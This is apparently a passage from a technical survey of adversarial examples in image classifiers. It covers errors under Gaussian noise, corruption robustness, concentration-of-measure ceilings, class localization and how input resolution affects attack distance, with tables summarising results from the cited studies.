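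The flat-boundary formula stays roughly accurate even when an image has many boundaries nearby. Suppose that 50 flat pieces of boundary surround an image at equal distances, in directions at right angles to each other, and that the error rate in noise is 1%. Each piece then accounts for about 0.02%, and the nearest error is 3.5σ away, compared with 2.3σ for a single flat boundary. The number of boundaries has a fairly small effect because the distance depends so weakly on the error rate. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and more distant, and that the training method affects both properties more than the network's architecture or test accuracy does.

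### Where the link weakens

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have a common cause, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to test images at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks. The overall average leaves out Gaussian noise. The noise-trained network was trained on images with noise of σ up to 0.1.

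| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Noise training and adversarial training both greatly improved accuracy on noisy images. Both also greatly raised accuracy on glass blur, but on the other four kinds of blur, noise training lowered it, while adversarial training raised it on two and slightly lowered it on two. Both methods greatly lowered accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offered an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for gradual changes across an image. Both kinds of training made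 networks much less sensitive to high-frequency changes but more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies. So robustness to Gaussian noise does not imply robustness to corruption in general, and the half-space argument gives no reason to expect that it should.

Even small differences in the noise can affect accuracy. The noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise. It was only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published versions of the same images, which are stored as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

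On MNIST, the link between errors in random noise and errors near clean images fails even for Gaussian noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network is robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, yet in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In "pepper" noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to a single extreme value, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

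The network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. If the threshold is at 0.5, no change of up to 0.3 can push a fully black or white pixel across it, so rounding removes the attack. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes such a pixel across the threshold about 5% of the time, which flips about 37 of the 784 pixels. Rounding makes the network's response far from linear, so the flat-boundary formula doesn't apply. Rounding works only because the digits are almost entirely black and white.

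Training on noise does not eliminate errors in noise either. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Training added fresh noise every time, so the gap comes from generalizing poorly to new photographs, not to new noise. Errors were also widespread, and for a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% under noise. In the flat-boundary model, this implies that each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

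More training data may reduce adversarial errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task where they could approximate an unlimited training set. Restricting the attacker to the data manifold removed 90% of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

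### Noise as a check on defences

Many published defences only made the gradient vanish or become useless, so PGD failed to find errors that were still there. Random noise doesn't use gradients, so this can't improve a network's accuracy in noise. If a defence moves the errors farther from clean images, and the boundary is roughly flat, the error rate in noise should fall.

Ford and colleagues applied this check to several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, using fewer brightness levels, and randomly resizing the image. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did. In the abstract of the ICML 2019 version, Ford and colleagues propose test error on noisy images as a standard measure for defences, because it takes little computation, unlike finding the distance to the nearest error.

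The check is useful for raising doubts about a defence, but it can wrongly fail or pass one. It would have counted against the adversarially trained MNIST network, which is robust to small changes in the maximum norm. A defence can also pass by removing most errors in noise while leaving some close to the clean images.

The noise must also be heavy enough. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered a flat boundary at distance ε and random changes drawn from a ball of radius δ. The chance that one such change crosses the boundary is at most

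½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

so it falls exponentially with dimension. They tested this on networks that distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image with an adversarial example, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to a given multiple of the attack's length. At five times the length, only 2.6% of the test images had any errors among the 2,000. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

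This is compatible with using noise as a check. In the flat-boundary model, 1% of noisy images are errors when the noise is √n/2.33 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. That is about 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times for a 224 by 224 photograph. Sutton and colleagues tested noise up to 10 times as long as the distance found by an attack, and at that length errors were more common than the model predicts. About 41% of the images had at least one error in 2,000 tries, while a flat boundary at that distance would produce an error about once in 70 million tries. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the nearest error, and a true distance about 40% shorter would be enough to explain the result.

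### Later evidence on noise and corruption

Researchers disagreed about whether adversarial robustness goes together with robustness to corruption. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted ImageNet and MNIST images, especially with fog and reduced contrast, and noted that this conflicted with Ford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

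Part of the disagreement seems to come from the strength of the attacks used in training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images when the size of the allowed change is well chosen. It worked better than training with Gaussian noise, which tended to prepare the network only for the σ used in training.

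Newer evidence is still mixed. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a score that is based on the spatial frequencies a network relies on and correlates with both corruption errors and adversarial errors. This suggests a shared cause, although the two kinds of error could each correlate with the score without predicting each other well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta and found that ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes still disturb their outputs. Large-scale training has therefore not removed the errors on altered images that Ford and colleagues' argument starts from.

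The most direct test of random noise is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 networks. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. For images that the network classifies correctly without noise, the noise column shows how often it stays correct when every pixel value changes by a random amount of up to 0.12. The last column shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

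| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training improved performance in noise more than noise training did, and noise training gave no protection against strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern across most of their networks and datasets. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reported a method that improves accuracy under random changes more than standard adversarial training does, but gives slightly lower accuracy under the worst changes. Good performance in noise is therefore a poor predictor of robust accuracy when training was designed to improve performance in noise.

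Ford and colleagues' formula predicts the zero in the second row, though it may look like evidence against them. With milder noise of up to 0.03 per value, the noise-trained network was right 99.1% of the time. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so for a 1% error rate the formula gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.04 to the nearest error. An attacker who may change every value by 0.03 can move the image by 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7, roughly 40 times as far. If the boundary were flat and 1.7 away, the error rate in the same noise would be too small for any test to measure.

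## Whether image data meet the assumptions

The sphere argument applies to images only if every set containing about 1% of the images is close to almost all the other images. Nobody can prove this without knowing the distribution of images, but Gilmer et al. disproved it for MNIST by finding a counterexample.

### A half-space far from most digits

They needed a set that contains 1% of all digits and lies far from the rest. They tried half-spaces, because the best error sets on the sphere are its intersections with half-spaces. A list of 1% of the test images would not work, because any single image has almost no probability under the distribution behind MNIST.

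On the sphere, all half-spaces with the same error rate are equally far from a typical point, because the points vary equally in every direction. Images of digits vary more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and in MNIST the first 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation. Gilmer and colleagues placed a plane across the first direction so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it, then measured the result on the test images.

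| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the top principal component | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space along a direction with little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The last figure is probably somewhat too high, because attacks can miss the nearest error.

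A theorem that covers every error set with an error rate of 1% also has to cover the half-space in the first row, so its upper limit on the average distance can't be below 6.59. Such a theorem might still be true, but it would allow errors five times as far away as the ordinary network's, so it couldn't explain why that network's errors are at 1.3. The error rate almost determined the distance on the concentric spheres, but on MNIST, adversarial training moved the errors from 1.3 to about 5.0 even though the adversarially trained network's error rate was twice as high.

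The distance to a half-space depends heavily on its direction. The half-space in the second row contains a hundredth as many digits as the one in the first row, but it is 78 times closer to a typical digit. A network whose answers depend on directions in which digits hardly vary can therefore have a very low error rate and still have errors very close to typical digits.

No trained network has the half-space in the first row as its error set. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a theorem restricted to the error sets of real models might give a tighter limit. Proving such a theorem would require facts about the models as well as the data.

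### Estimating the limit from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the search for such sets into a general method. For an error rate α and a distance ε, they define

h(α, ε) = the smallest value of μ(E_ε) among all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α

where E_ε is again E together with everything within ε of it. A classifier with an error rate of at least α can be robust on at most a share 1 − h(α, ε) of inputs. This share is a ceiling on robustness that depends only on the data, the error rate and the distance. If some set E attains the minimum, a classifier that is wrong exactly on E reaches the ceiling.

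Calculating h directly would require the distribution, which is unknown, and a search through every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues replace the distribution with a sample of images and search only a family of simple sets. If the family is too flexible, the search finds a set that fits the gaps between the sampled images and does much worse on new ones. The enlarged sets E_ε must be simple too, which is harder to guarantee. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on the sample and on new images differed greatly.

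For the maximum norm, they chose sets consisting of everything outside T boxes. Enlarging such a set shrinks the boxes, so the result belongs to the same family. For Euclidean distance, they used unions of T balls. They proved that the estimates converge to the true h as T grows, provided the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴ and the search finds the best set in the family.

Finding the best set is hard, so they used a rule of thumb. For the maximum norm, it picks out images that have many close neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It then places the errors outside the boxes, as far as possible from most images.

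On CIFAR-10, this produced a set containing 5.9% of the test images, which grew to 18.1% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had an error rate above 5.9% before any attack, so Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search at a similar error rate. They found a set containing 14.2% of the images, which grew to 29.2%, while attacks made the network err on 53.0%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the set grew to 8.3%, and attacks made the network err on 10.7%. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason for the network's vulnerability on CIFAR-10, but that on MNIST the network was already close to the limit set by concentration.

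The conclusion about MNIST doesn't follow. A search through a limited family of sets gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because a set outside the family might do better.

### Higher ceilings from half-spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better sets. They started from normally distributed data whose variance differs by direction. For Euclidean distance, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still holds if σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. The set that grows least is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction, the kind of set Gilmer and colleagues chose for MNIST. The inequality doesn't depend on the variance in the other directions or on how many there are.

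For the maximum norm, the best direction can be different. The distance from an input x to the half-space where w·x ≥ b is

(b − w·x) / (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)

so a good direction w has a lot of variation along it and a small sum of absolute weights. If the input values are independent and equally variable, the best half-space depends on just one of them. Prescott and colleagues search by taking each principal component, raising its weights to various powers, and keeping whichever half-space grows least. Higher powers put more of the weight on a few pixels.

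They first tested this on 30,000 samples of 784 independent standard normal numbers, where the right answer is known. If a set contains half of the samples and each value can change by up to 1, the smallest possible share of samples that are in the set or can be moved into it is 84.13%. Their half-space method found 84.18%, and the box method found 100%. For a set containing 5% of the samples, the true minimum is about 26%. The half-space method found 26.4% and the box method 89.8%.

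The table gives the resulting ceilings for images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. Since both methods search only some sets, the true ceiling should be at least as high as each figure, apart from sampling error.

| Images | Required error rate | Largest change per pixel value | Ceiling from boxes | Ceiling from half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 92.8% | 98.3% |
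| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 81.1% | 92.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 89.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% |

A classifier with a 5% error rate can be robust on at most 95% of images, so the CIFAR-10 figure is almost as high as possible. On MNIST, the limit had seemed close to the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network but turned out to be far above it. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of adversarial examples on these image sets.

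The estimates look reliable. Prescott and colleagues measured a half-space on images that weren't used to choose it, which is enough to show that a good half-space exists. On CIFAR-10, the result varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between five random splits of the data. The formal guarantee for finding the best half-space to an accuracy of δ requires a number of samples proportional to n·log(n)/δ². CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and the guarantee would need about 250 million for an accuracy of one percentage point, even ignoring the unknown constant.

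It is less clear what the figures mean for concentration, because a high ceiling in the maximum norm doesn't show that photographs are less concentrated than noise. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values of an input is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.25, which is about the spread of pixel values in CIFAR-10. Such noise is very strongly concentrated in Euclidean distance. Yet a half-space that depends on one value and contains 5% of the inputs grows to only 6.4% when each value can change by up to 8/255. The ceiling is then 93.6%, practically the same as for the photographs.

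The Euclidean results do show this. For the same noise, any set containing 5% of the inputs is within a distance of 0.98 of about 99% of all the inputs. But for CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found sets containing just over 5% of the test images that are within that distance of only about 6.5% of all the test images. They got about the same result with a half-space as with a union of five balls.

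On MNIST, the balls did much better than the half-space along the top principal component. At an error rate of about 1%, 23% of the digits lie within a distance of 4.74 of the half-space, compared with only 10% for the balls. A trained model also falls far short of the ceiling in Euclidean distance. At a distance of 1.5, attacks succeeded on 20% of digits against one of the most robust networks of the time, while Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set with a similar error rate that has only 2.1% of digits within that distance.

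### Error sets that no network would have

These ceilings do not take the labels into account. An error set could be the brightest 5% of photographs. Most other photographs are much darker, so a small change would not bring them into the set. But many of the brightest photographs are easy to recognise, and a well-trained network would be unlikely to misclassify them all. Building a classifier with this error set would require knowing the correct label of every other image. Both papers on estimating concentration acknowledge that their sets show only that a robust classifier could exist, and that learning algorithms may be unable to find it.

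*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2022) therefore requires the error set to lie where human labels are uncertain. This excludes sets like the brightest 5% of images. With fewer sets to choose from, the ceiling cannot rise, and it probably falls, because images that people find ambiguous tend to lie between classes, closer to ordinary images than very bright images are. This ceiling is a fairer standard for trained networks, but it no longer limits every classifier with a given error rate.

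### Classes that occupy little space

The theorems about class changes need a different test, because they apply even to a classifier that makes no errors. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They wanted to reconcile the theorems with the fact that people reliably recognize slightly changed images. People make mistakes on unchanged images, such as confusing a 6 with a badly written 5, so an absence of errors can't explain this reliability.

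Pal and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, with some room at the edge, and measure changes by Euclidean distance. A class is localized at rate ε if there is a set S with

- at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and
- a volume of at most C·exp(−nε), for some constant C.

(They call this "concentrated", but it is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strongest when probability is spread out.)

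Their first theorem is that if some classifier is robust to changes of up to ε on at least 1 − δ of inputs, at least one class is localized at rate ε. If all K classes are also equally common, every class is localized, with Kδ in place of δ.

1. The share of inputs that are not safe is an average over the classes. If the average is at most δ, it is at most δ for some class k.
2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k. A safe input of class k must be at least ε inside A, so almost all of the class lies in this inner core.
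3. A ball of radius ε around any point of the core fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volume of combined shapes, then gives

 Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(unit ball)^(1/n)

4. Since A lies inside the unit ball, the last volume is at least Vol(A). Rearranging gives

 Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A)

This condition is easier to satisfy than it sounds. At n = 3,072, a ball of radius 0.99 has less than one 20-trillionth the volume of a ball of radius 1, so a class spread evenly over the smaller ball is localized at a rate of 0.01.

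Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because all the classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues' second theorem also assumes that the classes are separated. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier is robust to changes of up to ε on at least 1 − δ − γ of inputs.

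The classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from all the other sets, then after a change of up to ε it is within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same. At most δ of the class lies outside S_k and at most γ lies within 2ε of another class's set, so at least 1 − δ − γ of the class keeps the label k under any change of up to ε.

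Pal and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common classes on a sphere. In the polar class, a point's angle from the north pole is equally likely to take any value up to 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The polar class's density has no upper limit at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' sphere theorem guarantees nothing. A classifier that cuts the sphere at the edge of the polar class is quite robust in any high dimension. A change of 0.01 can move a tenth of the polar class across the edge but almost none of the other class, because nearly all of that class lies close to the equator. About 5% of inputs are therefore vulnerable.

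The proof of the second theorem uses the distance between the sets but not their volume, so the theorem also applies to the concentric spheres, where it guarantees that some classifier is perfectly robust to any change below 0.15. This doesn't conflict with Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only classifiers that make errors. Showing that photographs are localized and well separated would prove that adversarial examples are avoidable in principle, but trained networks could still have them for the reason Gilmer and colleagues gave.

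### Measuring how much space image classes occupy

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three sets of larger images. VegSeed contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

They drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides aligned to the class's principal components, and calculated

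λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

The cube of all possible images has sides of length 1. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), so a larger λ means a smaller box.

| Values of λ | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
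| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side falls from 45% of the cube's width at 32 pixels to about 5% at 96. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. The extra dimensions mostly hold fine detail, which varies little from image to image.

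If a class fits into a box, its highest density is at least 1 divided by the volume of the box. Putting this into the corrected cube theorem gives an upper limit on the share of safe images that is no smaller than

exp( −n·(πγ − λ) ) / ( 2π·√(nγ) )

where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value. When πγ is well below λ, the exponential is enormous, and the theorem allows every image to be safe. For the theorem to guarantee any adversarial examples, γ must be roughly λ/π or more. That is about 0.25 for the average VegSeed class at 32 pixels, 0.21 for the least localized class in any of the datasets, and 0.93 for the average VegSeed class at 96 pixels.

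Replacing a photograph with mid-grey changes each value by at most 0.5, so the mean squared change is at most 0.25. The theorem therefore guarantees adversarial examples only once the allowed change is roughly large enough to erase the picture. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' attacks, a mean squared change of 0.00067 was enough to fool even the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, and less than 0.0001 was enough for most networks.

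### How far to trust the measurement

The exact values of λ are uncertain. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each one, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression. They describe this as a numerical device and don't claim that the copies represent the true class. Rotations and flips can make the box too large in some directions, while having so few original photographs can make it too small in others.

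Having barely more images than dimensions also exaggerates λ. The principal components are fitted to the sample, so some of them are directions in which those particular images happen to vary little. For 30,000 independent samples from a normal distribution, this would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32. The altered copies are far from independent, so the real effect could be larger. Part of the rise in λ with resolution is therefore an artefact, though 0.4 is small compared with the rise of 2.1 on VegSeed.

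The box has the opposite bias because it includes corners that contain no images, so the class occupies less space than the box. A smaller class has a higher density, which strengthens the case against applying the cube theorem.

Correcting any of these errors is unlikely to make the theorem apply. For it to apply at a mean squared change of 0.00067, λ would have to be about 0.002 and the average side of the box 99.8% of the cube's width, so photographs of seeds would have to fill almost the whole space of possible images.

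A more serious limitation is that λ is measured relative to the cube. Each dataset as a whole also occupies very little of the cube, so much of a class's localization comes from its members being photographs. Relative to the box around the whole dataset, λ for the average VegSeed class is only 0.37 at 32 pixels and 0.60 at 96, and for the average ResynthDB class it is 0.11 and 0.24. Even extreme localization would not rule out concentration of measure among the images themselves. Gilmer and colleagues proved their theorem for a sphere, and a class on a sphere is localized at every rate because the sphere has no volume in the space around it.

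The measurement therefore rules out the cube theorem as an explanation, but other theorems of this kind might still apply to image data. The half-spaces and balls are more direct evidence because they are actual sets that stay far from most images, but those results cover only images of 28 or 32 pixels a side. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are separated enough for Pal and colleagues' second theorem, a check they consider generally intractable for real images. They instead attacked trained networks and found that adversarial examples became easier to make at higher resolutions, even though the classes became more localized.

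## What happens when the input dimension is varied

Changing the resolution of a set of images without changing their content is a direct way to test the role of dimension. If high dimension brings errors close to the inputs, higher-resolution versions of the same images should be easier to attack.

### Enlarged digits

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, this raises the input dimension n from 784 to 3,136 without adding information. They proved that the best achievable robustness scales by b. Some classifier can protect a given share of the original digits from every Euclidean change of up to ε if and only if some classifier can protect the same share of the enlarged digits from every Euclidean change of up to bε.

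The proof turns a classifier for either size into one for the other:

1. To classify a large image with a small-image classifier, average each block first. Averaging shortens any change by at least a factor of b, so a change of up to bε in the large image becomes a change of at most ε in the small one. A digit that was safe from ε at the small size is therefore safe from bε at the large size.
2. To classify a small image with a large-image classifier, enlarge it first. This makes any change exactly b times as long, so a digit that was safe from bε at the large size is safe from ε at the small size.

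The length of the image vector also grows by a factor of b, so nothing has changed relative to the image. The same proof works for any set of images.

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. Ordinarily trained networks did not follow this scaling, and those for larger digits were far easier to fool. Since the theorem rules out any change in what is possible, they attribute this to the training. Adversarially trained networks did follow the scaling, and the size of the changes they could withstand doubled each time the side doubled. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks are close to the limit for any classifier. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because putting an averaging step in front of any 28-pixel classifier, good or bad, produces the same doubling.

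Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, with 56 by 56 images of digits, which have 3,136. Both sets have ten classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to image complexity, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are less alike and the classes are more spread out. This is plausible, but CIFAR-10 is also a harder task, on which networks make more errors before any attack.

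### Photographs at four resolutions

A sharper photograph contains finer detail that copying pixels cannot add. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They reused their sets of seed photographs (VegSeed), food photographs (Food-30) and AI-generated images (ResynthDB).

Three of the four architectures were convolutional networks: MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50. The fourth was a small classifier on top of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Each architecture came in four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, and two that cleaned their inputs, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. Each network was trained and tested at a single resolution, which made 64 networks for each image set and 192 in all.

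For every image that a network classified correctly, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used PGD to look for the smallest change that would alter the label. They calculated the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool the network on 90% of these images. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell about 6-fold on Food-30 between 64 and 400 pixels, 15-fold on VegSeed and over 20-fold on ResynthDB.

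Meanwhile, the number of pixels rose 39-fold. The total Euclidean distance, which is the square root of n times the mean squared change, increased on all three image sets. The table compares the results with two theoretical cases.

| From 64 to 400 pixels a side | Mean squared change | Total Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier, if larger images only copy pixels | unchanged | 6.25 times as long |
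| Cube theorem with a fixed density bound | 39 times smaller | unchanged |
| Food-30 | 5.6 times smaller | 2.6 times as long |
| VegSeed | 15 times smaller | 1.6 times as long |
| ResynthDB | about 22 times smaller | 1.3 times as long |

Whether attacks became easier depends on the measure. When images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the typical change per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale, fell from 4.5 to 1.9 on Food-30 and from about 2.1 to 0.5 on ResynthDB. The errors that PGD found were farther away in total distance. But image vectors became about 6.25 times as long, so relative to that length the errors were 2.4 to 4.7 times closer, compared with 6.25 times in the cube theorem's case.

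The ResynthDB figure also compares two different networks, because the most robust one was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels and a CLIP network with JPEG compression at 400. For that MobileNet alone, the mean squared change fell about 340-fold, and even the total distance shrank to a third. On ResynthDB, the total distance shrank for seven of the eight versions of MobileNet and ResNet-50 and stayed the same for the eighth. It grew for the other eight networks on that set and for all 16 on Food-30. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution may matter more when classes differ only in faint cues, as images from different generators do.

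CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the dimension of its input never changed. Yet the mean squared change needed to fool the CLIP networks on Food-30 fell 5- to 7-fold as the images got larger. An attacker who alters a 64-pixel image can produce only coarse patterns in the enlarged version, while a 400-pixel image also allows finer ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from the attacker's wider choice of patterns.

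Step 1 of the proof for enlarged digits also applies to real photographs. A classifier for 256-pixel photographs could average 4 by 4 blocks and pass the result to a 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would be about as robust per pixel as the 64-pixel network, apart from small differences between averaging and the study's method of shrinking. On Food-30, the best 64-pixel network withstood 3.7 times the mean squared change that the best 256-pixel network did. The geometry of the photographs therefore can't have made the loss of robustness unavoidable. However, networks for smaller images usually had lower clean accuracy, and under very small changes the high-resolution networks could still be right more often.

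More pixels don't always make a network less robust, even when robustness is measured by the change allowed to each pixel. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) adversarially trained a network on images 224 pixels on a side and tested it on larger ones. Both clean accuracy and robust accuracy in the maximum norm improved, reaching 76.9% and 57.3% at 256 pixels. This is a narrow test, since the side grew by only a seventh and the network stayed the same.

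Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If every label covers at least a share V of the cube, an extra distance of √(ln(1/V)/π), or 0.86 for ten equal regions, is enough to reach the chosen label. This distance doesn't depend on n, so as n grows it becomes negligible compared with a change of fixed size per pixel. The proof relies on the same density bound, which is unrealistic for photographs, so the measurements are a better guide. Averaged over target labels, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.2 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but rose to 3.9 at 400, which the researchers attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small changes.

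### Gradients that grow with the input

Dimension could be acting through the networks instead of the data, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argued in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They pointed out that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, which should make classification easier, so they looked for the fault in the classifier.

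Their argument corrects the linear one by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which shifting n inputs by ε each moves the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. In practice, m is smaller when n is larger. Designers start training with random weights of variance 1/n, so that a unit's output has about the same size however many inputs it has. If the weights are normally distributed, their average size is 0.8/√n, and the attack moves the output by

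ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) ≈ ε · n · 0.8/√n = 0.8 · ε · √n

When inputs have a typical size of 1, so does the output, in any dimension. An attack that changes each input by ε = 0.01 moves the output by 0.44 at n = 3,072 and by 3.1 at n = 150,528. A Euclidean attack with the same mean squared change has length ε√n, and the weight vector has length about 1, so it also moves the output in proportion to √n.

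The same growth occurs in a deep ReLU network before training. The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active. With hidden layers of h_1, …, h_k units, there are h_1·…·h_k paths. The standard starting weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and about half of the units are inactive, which cancels the 2. Each path therefore adds an amount proportional to 1/(n·h_1·…·h_k) to the mean square of the derivative. The weights are independent and average zero, so products of different paths average out, and

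average of (∂f/∂x_i)² ∝ (h_1·…·h_k) / (n·h_1·…·h_k) = 1/n

The widths of the layers cancel, so the derivative with respect to each pixel has a typical size of 1/√n, and an attack on all n pixels again has an effect proportional to √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this also holds for convolutional networks. Their theorem doesn't cover networks with skip connections. Layers that average their inputs make the gradient smaller.

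Training moves the weights away from their starting values, so the calculation may not hold afterwards. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, up to 256 pixels a side. After ordinary training, accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew as √n, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. Accuracy hardly fell until the growth was nearly gone. At equal accuracy, adversarially trained networks of every input size were about equally robust, as if each one first shrank its images to 32 pixels a side.

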